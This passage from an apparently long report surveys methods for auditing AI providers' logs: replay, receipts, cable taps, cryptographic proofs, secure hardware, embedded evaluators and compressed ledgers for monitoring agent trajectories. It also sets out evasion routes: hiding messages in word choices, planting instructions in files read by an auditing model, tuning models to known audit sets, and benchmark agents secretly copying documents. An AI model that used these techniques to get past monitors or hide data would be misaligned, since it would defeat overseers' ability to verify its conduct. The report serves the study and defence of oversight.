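The alternative to a tolerance is to make the computation exactly repeatable. Cankaya and colleagues report that many systems already give identical results if the hardware, software and number of simultaneous requests stay the same, and that the AI company DeepSeek has published code whose results don't depend on the number of requests. Training is harder to repeat exactly because each step depends on all the previous ones. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small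 set of added weights. Their result doesn't show that an auditor could replay the training of a large model from scratch, which involves thousands of GPUs constantly exchanging data.

Their experiments also show how hard it is to catch a rare violation by replaying a few steps. With 10 random checks in a run of 200 steps, the auditor has a 5 percent chance of catching a single bad step and a 41 percent chance of catching at least one of ten. The researchers then directed most of the checks at steps where the provider's own reports looked unusual. For two kinds of tampering with the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment), this cut the audit time needed for a 90 percent chance of selecting a bad step by 49 and 67 percent. Skipped updates looked normal in the reports, and for these the targeted audit took 38 percent longer than a random one. The researchers also knew which steps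 were bad when they set the number of checks, and a real auditor wouldn't. A provider that knows how the auditor targets checks can make its bad entries look ordinary.

### Evidence that the provider doesn't control

The auditor needs evidence from outside the log to detect entries that never reached it. Beshane's prototype gives users some of this evidence by returning a signed receipt for each decision. Anyone who keeps their receipt can later challenge the provider to produce the matching record and show that it is in the tree.

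The receipt also shows whether the record had reached the disk, because a power cut could erase it before then. Waiting for the disk cut the prototype's throughput from about 27,000 requests per second to about 240. The service in the running example averages 386 requests per second, so a single copy of the prototype couldn't keep up in this safer mode.

The records contain hashes of the prompts rather than the prompts themselves, and a receipt doesn't prove that the model ran as claimed. Receipts also work best when the user has a grievance, since someone who asked for a nerve-agent recipe and got it has no reason to show the receipt to an auditor.

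Cankaya and colleagues propose instead to collect the evidence from the network cables, by placing a device on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes all traffic in both directions and sends the auditor only the hashes. A reply can reach a user only over these cables, so the auditor receives its hash even if the provider's log omits it. If the auditor later challenges that hash, the provider has to supply matching data to a secure facility, which hashes the data again and can replay the computation.

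The provider would worry that the auditor's device might leak customers' data, and the auditor would worry that the provider might tamper with the device. The design avoids any processor that both sides must trust. Passive optical splitters, which copy a light signal without electronics, let the provider see everything that goes to the auditor and confirm that it consists only of correct hashes. The device also overwrites parts of each packet where the provider could hide a message, using random numbers that both sides help generate. Each side commits to a number, both reveal theirs, and the device combines the two.

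A hash can start or end partway through an interaction. In one of the paper's examples, each hash covers 150 one-token packets, and two replies are 120 and 70 tokens long. The first hash covers all of the first reply and 30 tokens of the second. So the provider has to keep an index of which pieces of an interaction belong to which hash, and an auditor who wants complete interactions may have to challenge several consecutive hashes.

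Nobody has built the complete device, although its main components are in commercial use. The researchers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They aim to detect undeclared computing work, for example under an international agreement, and leave it to others to define forbidden outputs. For the auditor of a public service, the taps would largely solve the problem of missing entries, but not the problem of rarity. If the provider destroys the originals of 1,000 dangerous interactions, the auditor still needs millions of random challenges to be likely to hit one of the gaps.

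### False alarms and unwatched routes

Random challenges deter cheating only if a failed check is good evidence of cheating. Suppose an auditor replays 3 million entries from a log of a billion, using a method that wrongly flags one honest entry in 100,000. The audit will raise about 30 false alarms. If the provider had altered 1,000 of the billion entries, there would be about three real alarms as well, which the provider could plausibly blame on rounding errors too. An auditor who sees harmless alarms every month may also stop investigating alarms.

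Auditors can partly address false alarms by treating each kind of check separately. A hash that doesn't match almost always means that the data changed, through tampering or a storage fault, so even one mismatch deserves an investigation. Replay with a tolerance produces some false alarms, but the parties can measure how many on an honest system before the audit begins. They can also agree in advance what follows a flag, such as an exact rerun on the original type of hardware. Judgements about content are probably the noisiest, since AI readers raised many false alarms even in the experiments with doctored records. A threshold such as IMMACULATE's three permitted flags protects honest providers from false alarms, but it also lets a dishonest one cheat a little.

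The taps also miss any data that doesn't pass through them. A provider could answer some requests from a building that the auditor doesn't know about, or send data out of a monitored one by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya and colleagues treat both as separate problems, which would require inspectors to guard the site and somebody to keep track of AI chips. Strict rules that slow the monitored machines could make the first problem worse by giving the provider a reason to move work elsewhere. This is one reason exact replay should slow the service as little as possible.

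The provider can also hide data in the text that leaves through the monitored cables. Exact replay would prevent this, but if replay has to tolerate rounding differences, the provider can encode a message by choosing between words that are almost equally likely. Cankaya and colleagues put the capacity of this method at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a 4-kilobyte recipe would need about 320,000 tokens of innocent-looking text, which makes this a poor way to serve ordinary users. But 200,000 GPUs at full speed could send out 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a 1-terabyte model in under three days.

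An auditor of a public service can test for hidden buildings by posing as a customer. It sends a request, notes when the reply arrives, and asks the provider to open the fingerprints from that moment. If the reply isn't among them, it bypassed the taps. If 1 percent of traffic bypasses the taps, 300 such requests have a 95 percent chance of revealing it. A provider that diverts only the requests its classifier flags as dangerous would pass this test, unless the classifier also flags the auditor's requests.

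## Computing the answer on the full log

Random challenges leave most of a log unread. The alternative is to run the auditor's query over every entry on the provider's machines and release only the answer, which may be a single bit. Mathematics, secure hardware or people the provider allows on site can give the auditor reason to believe that answer.

### Checking answers with a secret number

Suppose the auditor can watch the interactions go by once, for example through a device on the provider's network cables, but can't store them. The provider stores them and may lie about them later. *Split Tallies* (Alpay and Sarıoğlu, 2026) describes a line of work on this problem by Chakrabarti, Cormode, McGregor and Thaler. In it, the party with the data sends extra material that lets a checker with very little memory verify an answer.

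A small table is enough to show how this can work. Suppose four accounts asked the following numbers of questions about poisons:

| | Account A | Account B | Account C | Account D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Week 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Week 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Week 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The auditor secretly picks a random number r from 0 to 100, say 5, and keeps one running total per account. For each question about poisons, it adds 1 in week 1, r in week 2, r² in week 3 and r³ in week 4. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so the auditor keeps only the remainder after dividing by 101. With r = 5, the weights are 1, 5, 25 and 24, because 125 leaves a remainder of 24. At the end of the month, the totals for accounts A to D are 27, 39, 97 and 55. The auditor keeps these four numbers and r, and discards the table.

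Later an investigation focuses on accounts B and D, and the auditor asks how many such questions the two accounts sent in total each week. The provider answers 0, 4, 2 and 1. The auditor applies the weights and gets 0 × 1 + 4 × 5 + 2 × 25 + 1 × 24 = 94. Its own totals for B and D are 39 and 55, which also add up to 94, so it accepts the answer.

If the provider hides the question from week 4 and answers 0, 4, 2 and 0, the weighted sum is 70 and the auditor rejects. In general, a false answer is off by some amounts d₁ to d₄, and it passes only if

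d₁ + d₂r + d₃r² + d₄r³ = 0 (modulo 101).

This equation has at most three solutions for r, so a false answer passes with a probability of at most 3 in 101. A larger prime makes the risk negligible.

The same method works for one yes/no fact about each of the billion interactions, in a table of about 31,623 rows and columns. With a 61-bit prime, the auditor's totals and the provider's answer each take up about 250 kilobytes. The auditor can look up any interaction by asking for its column. INDEX required 125 megabytes for this, but here the provider hears the question before it sends the column. A table with more columns and fewer rows would shorten the provider's answer and lengthen the auditor's list of totals. Cormode, Thaler and Yi let the two sides exchange several rounds of messages, which for many questions reduces both the answer and the list to a size that grows only with the logarithm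 of the log's length.

The auditor can use the method to verify sums, but not to judge whether a text is dangerous. In the example, the auditor's device had to use a fixed check to detect questions about poisons as they went by. If the table held the raw text instead, the auditor could retrieve any passage and be sure it was genuine, but would still have to read it. The totals also cover only the traffic that passed the device.

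### Why the number must stay secret

A provider that knew r was 5 could have answered 1, 4, 1 and 2. The weighted sum is again 94, so the auditor would have accepted the answer even though three of the four numbers are wrong.

Alpay and Sarıoğlu prove how much this secrecy matters in a related problem. A provider maintains a sorted list of, say, suspended accounts, and the auditor watches every addition, deletion and lookup. The method tracks the gaps between entries. If account numbers run from 1 to 10 and the list contains 3 and 7, the gaps run from 0 to 3, from 3 to 7 and from 7 to 11. To show that account 5 is not on the list, the provider cites the gap from 3 to 7. If it later adds account 5, the gaps from 3 to 5 and from 5 to 7 replace that one.

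The auditor uses a secret number to calculate two running products, one for gaps that appear and one for gaps that disappear. At the audit, the provider lists the gaps that remain, the auditor includes them in the second product, and the two products must then match. The auditor stores only five numbers and a yes/no flag. After a million operations, a provider that gave even one false answer has less than a one in 270 billion chance of passing, however much computing power it has. But the auditor catches the false answer only at the audit, and somebody may have acted on it by then.

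An auditor that makes no random choices needs far more memory. If two different lists leave the same contents in its memory, the provider can swap one for the other undetected, just as two logs with the same digest must get the same verdict. For a list of a million accounts out of two million possible ones, Alpay and Sarıoğlu show that this auditor needs nearly two million bits, or 250 kilobytes, compared with 40 bytes for the five numbers. Random choices don't help if the provider can see them. If the auditor has less memory than this and never rejects an honest provider, some dishonest strategy still passes every time.

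The random challenges for opening log entries could come from a public source because the provider had already committed to the log when they appeared. Here the auditor picks its number before the provider answers, so the number has to stay hidden. Each gap also carries a number that shows when it appeared. Without these numbers, a provider could cite a gap that didn't exist yet and create it afterwards. Alpay and Sarıoğlu give such a forgery, which takes three operations and always passes.

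### Proofs about a log the auditor never saw

Usually the auditor has not watched the traffic and has only the root hash the provider published. The provider can then supply a *succinct proof*, a short file that lets the auditor verify that a computation gave a certain result without repeating it. In the running example, the proof would show that the log with this root has a billion entries and that version 2 of the agreed check flags none of them. If the proof is also *zero-knowledge*, it reveals nothing else about the log.

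To make such a proof, the provider breaks the computation into basic steps and writes an equation for each. It encodes all the intermediate values in polynomials, commits to them, and shows that the equations hold at a random point. A false computation would pass at very few points, for the same reason that a false answer in the example above passed for at most three values of r.

The difficulty is the amount of computation all those equations require. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical overhead at 1,000 times the original computation or more. It cites an earlier system, zkLLM, that needs about 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with up to 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a billion interactions would take one machine about 28,500 years. A simple word search needs much less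 computation. Searching 4 terabytes takes about an hour at a gigabyte per second, so with a thousandfold overhead, proving the search would take six or seven weeks, not counting the time to prove the hashes. But a word search would miss any recipe that avoids the listed words.

Anchuri and colleagues propose a proof that requires less computation because it checks only a sample of the model's work. The provider uses a Merkle tree to commit to every intermediate value in the neural network. The checker picks one output value at random, and the provider opens it along with all the values in the previous layer that feed into it. The checker recomputes the output from these values and the model's agreed weights. It then picks one of these previous-layer values at random and repeats the step, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. Checking scattered values would work less well, because a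 substituted model's values usually differed detectably from the agreed model's only in the later layers.

This takes milliseconds instead of minutes. At 10 milliseconds per proof, one machine could cover a billion interactions in about four months. In tests on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, a substituted model with very different behaviour never passed, and several attempts to forge the intermediate values also failed. The opened values reveal something about the model, so the proof is not zero-knowledge.

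The formal guarantee covers only a provider that substitutes a model with substantially different behaviour. This is useful to a customer who wants to know whether the advertised model is answering. It is much less useful for checking a claim that nothing was flagged, because a provider could hide 1,000 flags by falsifying only one verdict in a million and computing the rest honestly. The evidence that the method resists this kind of forgery comes from the attacks the researchers tried.

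They also describe a protocol for two servers that run the same computation, at least one of them honestly. If the results differ, the checker repeatedly halves the disputed part until it reaches a single step that it can recompute itself. In a log audit, the second server would need its own copy of the log.

Even a full proof establishes only that F = 0 for one check on one committed log. The proof would still be valid if the check missed every nerve-agent recipe, or if the provider removed the recipes before computing the root.

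### Models that pass the audit and fail in use

A provider may also be able to tune a model to the audit. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines schemes in which a provider proves that a hidden model is accurate or fair on an audit dataset. The cryptography ensures that the provider deploys the model it tested. But if the provider knows the dataset before it commits to the model, it can compose training data that produce good behaviour on that dataset and bad behaviour elsewhere. It then trains the model honestly on those data, so every proof is valid.

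In one experiment the model passed the audit with over 99 percent accuracy but got less than 30 percent right on new examples from the same distribution. Simple statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data didn't reveal the manipulation. The researchers also reviewed nine recent schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. The papers on three of these don't give enough detail for a firm verdict, but they suggest using public datasets, which would make the schemes vulnerable.

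The study is about certifying models, but a log audit that relies on a classifier's measured sensitivity would have the same weakness. A provider that knows the auditor's 72 test cases can train a classifier that recognises those 72 and little else. The classifier would pass the sensitivity test and then flag nothing in the log, and the provider could prove both results.

Luck and colleagues prove that a scheme is secure if the test data are independent of both the model and its training data. In a log audit, the provider would first commit to the classifier, and the auditor would then measure its sensitivity on cases the provider has never seen. Once the provider has learned much of the test set, the auditor can't use it again. This makes the shortage of realistic dangerous examples more serious and is a reason to run the test where the provider can't watch.

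### Running the check in secure hardware

A trusted execution environment encrypts its memory so that the machine's owner can't read or change what happens inside. When the environment starts, the chip computes a hash of the loaded program and signs the hash with a key that never leaves the chip. Anyone who trusts the chip's manufacturer can check the signature and compare the hash with that of a published program.

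*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test a secret model on secret questions. The provider encrypts its model and the auditor encrypts its test program and data, so that only the secure environment can decrypt both. The program runs in isolation and produces one overall score. The environment then signs and publishes a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test. Users can later ask for a similar statement with each reply, to show that the reply came from the tested model.

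The same steps would work for a log. The provider would load the log, and the auditor would load the check. The program would confirm that the log matches the published root and then count the flagged entries, without showing the test cases to the provider or the conversations to the auditor.

The prototype ran a compressed Llama model with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's secure hardware. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a GPU. If each interaction in the running example has about 1,000 tokens, checking the whole month would cost $58 million in the secure environment and $1.2 million on a GPU. These are probably overestimates, because the model would mostly be reading text, which takes less computing per token than writing it. Only a compressed model fitted into memory, and it scored 51 percent on a general knowledge test, against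 59 percent for the uncompressed version. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with similar protection to reduce the overhead to as little as five times the cost on an unprotected GPU, which would bring the month's cost to around $6 million.

All this depends on the hardware manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such hardware. An auditor can run the same check on chips from several manufacturers and rely on whichever it trusts. That makes the result more credible but the log less safe, because a flaw in any one chip could expose it.

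### Forty questions with four possible answers

An auditor can't follow up a suspicion with a fixed program. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) instead puts a language model in the secure environment. The model takes questions from the outside auditor, searches the provider's files, and replies only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A simple filter blocks any other output, so the auditor can't get the model to output the files' contents.

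The auditor could still extract data one answer at a time, for example by asking whether the first bit of a password is 1, then the second. The provider therefore limits the number of questions. With four possible answers, each reply carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits. That is too little to reconstruct a 256-bit key, let alone a log. But singling out one interaction among a billion takes only 30 bits, leaving 50 for learning private facts about the user. The limit applies only to a single session, so the leakage adds up if the auditor returns every month.

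Rowstron tested the system on the published code for 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes. When given the wrong paper, the system correctly reported in all 21 cases that the code did not implement it. Three of the five questions concerned only the code, such as whether it seemed complete, so changing the paper should not have affected the answers, but 18 of those 63 answers changed. Rowstron attributes this to borderline cases, but an auditor who certifies rare events needs more stable answers.

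The test emulated the secure hardware and used Google's Gemini 3 Pro, running on remote servers, as the reading model. The code was therefore hidden from the party asking the questions, but the company running the model could see it. A smaller model could run entirely inside the secure environment, but it would be less capable.

The provider can also hide instructions to the model in its files, such as an order to ignore errors. Rowstron concludes that the system can't reliably prevent this. Instead, both sides sign a chained record of every file the model read, so the provider leaves evidence of the attempt. This deters a company that fears a lawsuit, but only if somebody later examines the evidence. If the model is publicly available, the provider can practise on its own copy until it finds wording that works. In a log of conversations, users write much of the text, so any of them could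 plant such an instruction.

This design is better at finding a dangerous output than at ruling one out. In a typical configuration, the model may make up to 50 requests to the provider's files per question, or 2,000 in a session of 40 questions. A request can search the whole collection, but the provider's own software runs the search and could omit results. The model detects an omission only if it later opens a file that an earlier search should have returned. A fixed program would have to go through every entry to support a claim that nothing was flagged.

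### Checking encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them and produce an encrypted result. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses it to let an outside service check an agent's tool calls before they run. Software on the user's side turns each proposed call and its context into a list of numbers and encrypts it. The service compares the list with encrypted examples of unsafe calls and returns encrypted similarity scores. The user's software decrypts the scores and blocks the call if the highest one exceeds a threshold.

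One comparison with 16 examples took 0.176 seconds. A billion comparisons would take one machine five and a half years, or 2,000 machines about a day. That is far less computation than a full proof for a large model. Encryption didn't change the decision in any of 760 test measurements.

The system reached an F1 score of 0.84 on 1,252 proposed calls. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, and if the two were equal, each would be 84 percent. But the share of correct flags depends on how common unsafe calls are in the test, and it would be much lower if only one call in a million were unsafe.

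The design also does not protect an auditor from a provider it distrusts. Luo and colleagues assume that the service follows the protocol but may try to learn the data, and they trust the software that encrypts the input and reads the result. In a log audit, that software would belong to the provider, which could encrypt a harmless text in place of the real one or misreport the score. The auditor would therefore also need a proof or secure hardware on the provider's side.

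### People inside the company

None of these methods can detect whether interactions bypassed the log. Someone who can read the logging code, look for services that don't use it and question the engineers has a better chance of finding out.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Only an AAL-4 audit could rule out material deception by the company. Certifying that no dangerous output occurred would seem to require that level, because a single hidden interaction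 could make the claim false.

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

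Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits, however. So even the evaluators with the deepest access can't read a sample of customers' conversations. They may be able to examine how Anthropic's monitoring works, but they depend on the company's own counts and summaries to know what users received.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will look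 for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's monitors missed. METR can sample the run's records itself, so its findings could provide evidence of the monitors' sensitivity that doesn't come from the monitors.

One of the four claims that Apollo Research will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. This is an absence claim, but the team's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold material because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, though it has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable. If the team finds no attempt, that finding will cover only the records OpenAI let it see.

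Conversations with staff could help fill the gaps, but OpenAI controls those too. Under Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, the team can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, the team may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to employees OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

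The evaluators' independence is also in question. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for an evaluation, and that the two companies also run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

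How much deep access helps depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what they could see. More queries and computing power helped more than access to a classifier's internals when the auditor was measuring whether the classifier treated two groups differently. But internal access was decisive for detecting that a developer had passed off the response to one input as the response to another. The target models in both tests were tiny, so the results may not carry over to large language models. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could not even query the main model involved.

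People who read a sample inside the company face the same statistical limits as readers outside it. A team of six that spent four months only reading random interactions, at three minutes each, would get through about 80,000. If the team found no dangerous interactions, that would show that fewer than one in 27,000 was dangerous, so a month of one billion interactions could still include about 37,000 dangerous ones. The team could establish more by confirming that the log is complete, testing the check on new cases and then watching it run over every entry. That would require access to customers' conversations, at least for the program that runs the check.

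## Experiments with shortened records

When an auditor thinks of a new rule, a program must reread the whole log to check it. This takes a lot of computation for AI agents, since the record of a single task can run to 20,000 words. It takes less to have a language model read each record once and write a short summary to use for all later checks. Auditors can't answer every later question from these summaries, but they may still be able to answer most of the ones they ask.

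*Write Once, Check Many* tests this on 900 trajectories, 300 from each of three benchmarks. In SHADE-Arena, agents do office work such as sending emails and filling in spreadsheets, and in half of the selected runs the agent also completed a hidden harmful task. The other two benchmarks, τ-bench and τ²-bench, contain customer service conversations for airlines, shops and a telecoms company.

A Gemma model with 12 billion parameters (12B for short) turns each trajectory into a *ledger*. It is told to record facts without judging them, and it isn't told which rules the auditor will check later. There are two kinds of ledger. The more successful kind is a prose account of every action in order, with recipients, amounts and results, and the other has seven fixed sections. The same Gemma model then acts as a reader, receiving one rule and the ledger but not the original record. It decides whether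 the agent broke the rule and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

On SHADE-Arena, the prose ledgers averaged about 1,900 tokens, compared with a median of 27,800 for the full records. The reduction depends on the length of the record. An interaction in the running example has only about 1,000 tokens, so its ledger might be longer than the original.

The paper uses four types of rule, which it calls policies. An *atomic* policy forbids one action, such as completing a purchase. A *paraphrased* policy forbids the same action without naming the software tool that performs it. A *compositional* policy depends on several facts at once. One forbids emails to any address the user never mentioned, so the reader has to compare the recipients with the user's messages. The two policies in a *contrastive* pair differ in one detail, and in half of the pairs that difference changes the correct answer.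 For example, one policy might set a spending limit one cent above the largest purchase, and the other one cent below it. Scripts worked out the correct answers from the results of the agents' tool calls.

### Ledgers against full records

The study's main measure is AUC, short for "area under the curve", where the curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen record with a violation gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen record without one, counting a tie as half. Suppose two records with violations score 8 and 3, and three records without violations score 5, 1 and 1. The record with the violation scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

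The table shows the results on SHADE-Arena. The atomic results come from 100 of the 300 trajectories.

| What the reader received | AUC, atomic policies | AUC, compositional policies |
|---|---|---|
| Prose ledger (12B reader) | 0.882 | 0.777 |
| Ledger with fixed sections (12B reader) | 0.865 | 0.705 |
| Full record (12B reader) | 0.881 | 0.706 |
| Full record (31B reader) | 0.923 | 0.713 |
| Names, addresses and amounts extracted by a script (12B reader) | 0.802 | 0.624 |

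With the prose ledger, the small model did as well on atomic policies as with the full record. On compositional policies, it beat a 31-billion-parameter model that reread everything. But there were only four compositional policies, and nearly all of the advantage came from the one about unmentioned recipients, where the ledger scored 0.840 and the two rereading models scored 0.591 and 0.630. The ledger's average lead on the other three policies was between 0.01 and 0.02.

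The ledger reader was significantly more accurate than the same model with the full record in four of the eight combinations of benchmark and policy type, and there was no significant difference in the other four. The 31B model was clearly better on τ-bench policies that required counting orders or adding up payments. It also did slightly better on contrastive pairs where the correct answer flipped, judging both versions correctly in 92 percent of them, compared with 88 percent for the ledger reader and 60 percent for the 12B model with the full record.

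General-purpose text compression did much worse. LLMLingua-2, a widely used compressor, isn't designed to keep the recipients, amounts and files that these policies depend on. When it reduced the records to the length of a typical ledger, the AUC on atomic policies was 0.513, hardly better than guessing. At four times that length, the AUC rose to 0.739. Keeping only the earliest tool calls gave an AUC of 0.503.

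Writing a ledger takes about as many tokens as reading the full record once, so it saves tokens only if the ledger is reused. For a single policy, the ledger took 34,000 tokens per SHADE-Arena trajectory, including the writing, and rereading took 30,100. For eight policies checked separately, the ledger took 48,800 tokens and rereading took 240,400, about five times as many. The saving nearly disappears if the auditor has all the policies at the start and checks them in one request. In a test of this with ten policies, the ledger took 48,000 tokens and the full record took 51,000. Ledgers are therefore most useful to an auditor whose questions arrive over months.

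### Why a shorter record can help

Since a ledger can't contain more information than the record it came from, a reader that does better with the ledger must have failed to use something in the full record.

Several experiments support this. When the 12B model had to list the relevant actions before judging the full record, its AUC on SHADE-Arena's compositional policies rose from 0.706 to 0.758, which was no longer significantly different from its AUC with the ledger. The ledger's writer does much the same work in advance, once instead of once per policy. Adding a full log of the agent's actions after the ledger lowered the reader's AUC from 0.777 to 0.691. Putting the log before the ledger gave 0.740, so both the extra length and the order seem to matter. Another small model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 0.541 with the full records and 0.648 with the ledgers.

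Paraphrasing shows a similar weakness. When the 12B model read the full record of the telecoms conversations, removing the tool names from the policies reduced its AUC from 0.971 to 0.816. The ledger reader's AUC changed by less than 0.02 on all three benchmarks, perhaps because the ledger already described the tool calls in plain words.

A stronger reader would gain less from shortened records. An auditor with a good model and enough money should still prefer the full record. The paper recommends that organisations keep the full records and have a person review them before any serious decision.

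### What the ledgers leave out

The researchers checked 611 completed actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file. The prose ledgers included that detail for 78 percent of the actions, and mentioned it together with the right action for 71 percent. The ledgers with fixed sections mentioned the two together for 30 percent. Most of the losses occurred where the writer had merged repeated actions, for example by writing that the agent had booked ten tickets. A reader of that line can't tell whether one of the tickets cost too much.

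Long outputs caused larger losses. In 159 further runs, agents operated a computer, and most of the text in the logs came from files and command results. Here the prose ledger had an AUC of 0.770, compared with 0.896 for the full record. The researchers examined 20 attacks that the 12B model caught with the full record but missed with a fixed-section ledger. In eight cases, the ledger omitted the evidence, including a command that secretly copied documents to a hidden folder. In six, the ledger contained the evidence but the model overlooked or misjudged it, and the other six had various explanations. Adding the agent's important actions back in full raised the AUC from 0.743 to 0.855, but made the ledger almost as long as the full record.

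Ledgers also did poorly when a violation depended on a message's content. On two policies about private information and unrequested transactions, the prose ledger's AUC was 0.559, against 0.685 for the same model with the full record. The reader gave the lowest suspicion score to 36 of the 43 records in which the agent had sent someone's private information to another person. This is a problem for the running example, because a nerve-agent recipe is dangerous for its text and the model may take no other action.

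Leaving out who did something can cause false alarms. In the telecoms conversations, customers could change settings on their own phones, and the ledgers often recorded these changes without attributing them to the customer. One policy prohibited the agent from switching on roaming. In 14 conversations where the agent had obeyed, the ledger recorded that roaming was switched on but not that the customer had done it, and the reader flagged 12 of them. It flagged none of the other 247 conversations where the agent had obeyed.

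If the auditor expects questions about single actions, a script may be better than a language model. On τ-bench, where the logs include the details of each tool call, a script that listed these details had an AUC of 0.963 on atomic policies, versus 0.938 for the prose ledger. For half of these runs, though, the script had access to details that the ledger's writer didn't receive. The script also left out the user's messages, and it did no better than chance on compositional policies.

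The study did not test agents that try to make the writer omit evidence. A ledger also cannot correct a false record, such as those Dai and colleagues produced by altering an agent's software.

### Knowing in advance what to look for

If the auditor knows which risks matter, the software can prioritise information about them. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compresses each trajectory into 16 vectors, or lists of numbers. Its compressor is trained on trajectories labelled safe or unsafe, so it learns to keep whatever helps predict the label. A second model then judges the full trajectory with the 16 vectors attached.

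With the model Qwen3-8B, TRACE classified 91.6 percent of the cases in one benchmark correctly and caught 87.2 percent of the unsafe ones. The same model with ordinary training scored 80.2 and 64.5 percent. Replacing the learned part of the compressor with random values reduced the accuracy to 70.8 percent, so the improvement did not come merely from having 16 more inputs. TRACE's safety score also fell less as texts grew to more than 8,000 words, from about 79 to 76 percent, while the score of MAGE, an earlier system, fell from 78 to 55 percent. MAGE updates a written memory while the agent is still working, so it has to select what to keep before it is clear what will matter.

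However, an auditor couldn't use the 16 vectors as a summary. The second model needs the full trajectory as well as the vectors, so the method doesn't reduce the amount of reading, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that people can't read the vectors directly. The training labels also determine which risks the compressor keeps, and how well it performs on other kinds of risk is unknown. The paper's main results cover accuracy and the share of unsafe cases caught, but not the false alarm rate.

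Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, select which actions a language model examines and leave the record unchanged. Simple rules screen each action before the agent carries it out. A rule can match a single action or a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something to an outside address. If a rule matches, Claude Sonnet 5.5 examines the action and the steps that led to it. The researchers also used Claude to improve the rules and its own instructions, based on mistakes in a separate set of runs. On 149 runs from a workplace benchmark, they compared this selective audit with an audit of every action.

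| | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Actions examined per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% (66 of 81) | 11.8% (8 of 68) | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Selected actions | 72.8% (59 of 81) | 5.9% (4 of 68) | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The selective audit used 69 percent fewer tokens and missed seven more unsafe runs. Its lower false alarm rate is less certain, because the difference is only four runs and the same system flagged 8 of 33 safe runs in an earlier validation set. The detection rate is also uncertain, because in 14 of the 59 detections the only evidence was a refusal by Anthropic's safety filter to process the request, which the researchers counted as a detection. One of these refusals depended on the word "silently" in a task about taking screenshots. Without refusals, the selective audit would have detected at least 45 of the 81 unsafe runs.

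The audit of every action caught ten unsafe runs that the selective audit missed. In five of them, the rules had skipped the decisive action. Two of those actions were mouse clicks, which the benchmark recorded by element number without the button's text, so no rule could have recognised from the log what the agent was clicking.

### A simulation of missing logs

All these experiments gave the writer or auditor a complete or nearly complete record of each run. In *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax*, Lim (2026) looks at what happens when logs are partly or entirely missing. Lim simulated 1.35 million cases in which an imaginary agent handles payment disputes, and states that the results are not evidence about real payment systems.

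| Logs of inputs and outputs | Failures that could be diagnosed | Catastrophic failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6.17% |
| Partial | 37.41% | 5.04% |
| Complete | 78.57% | 3.41% |

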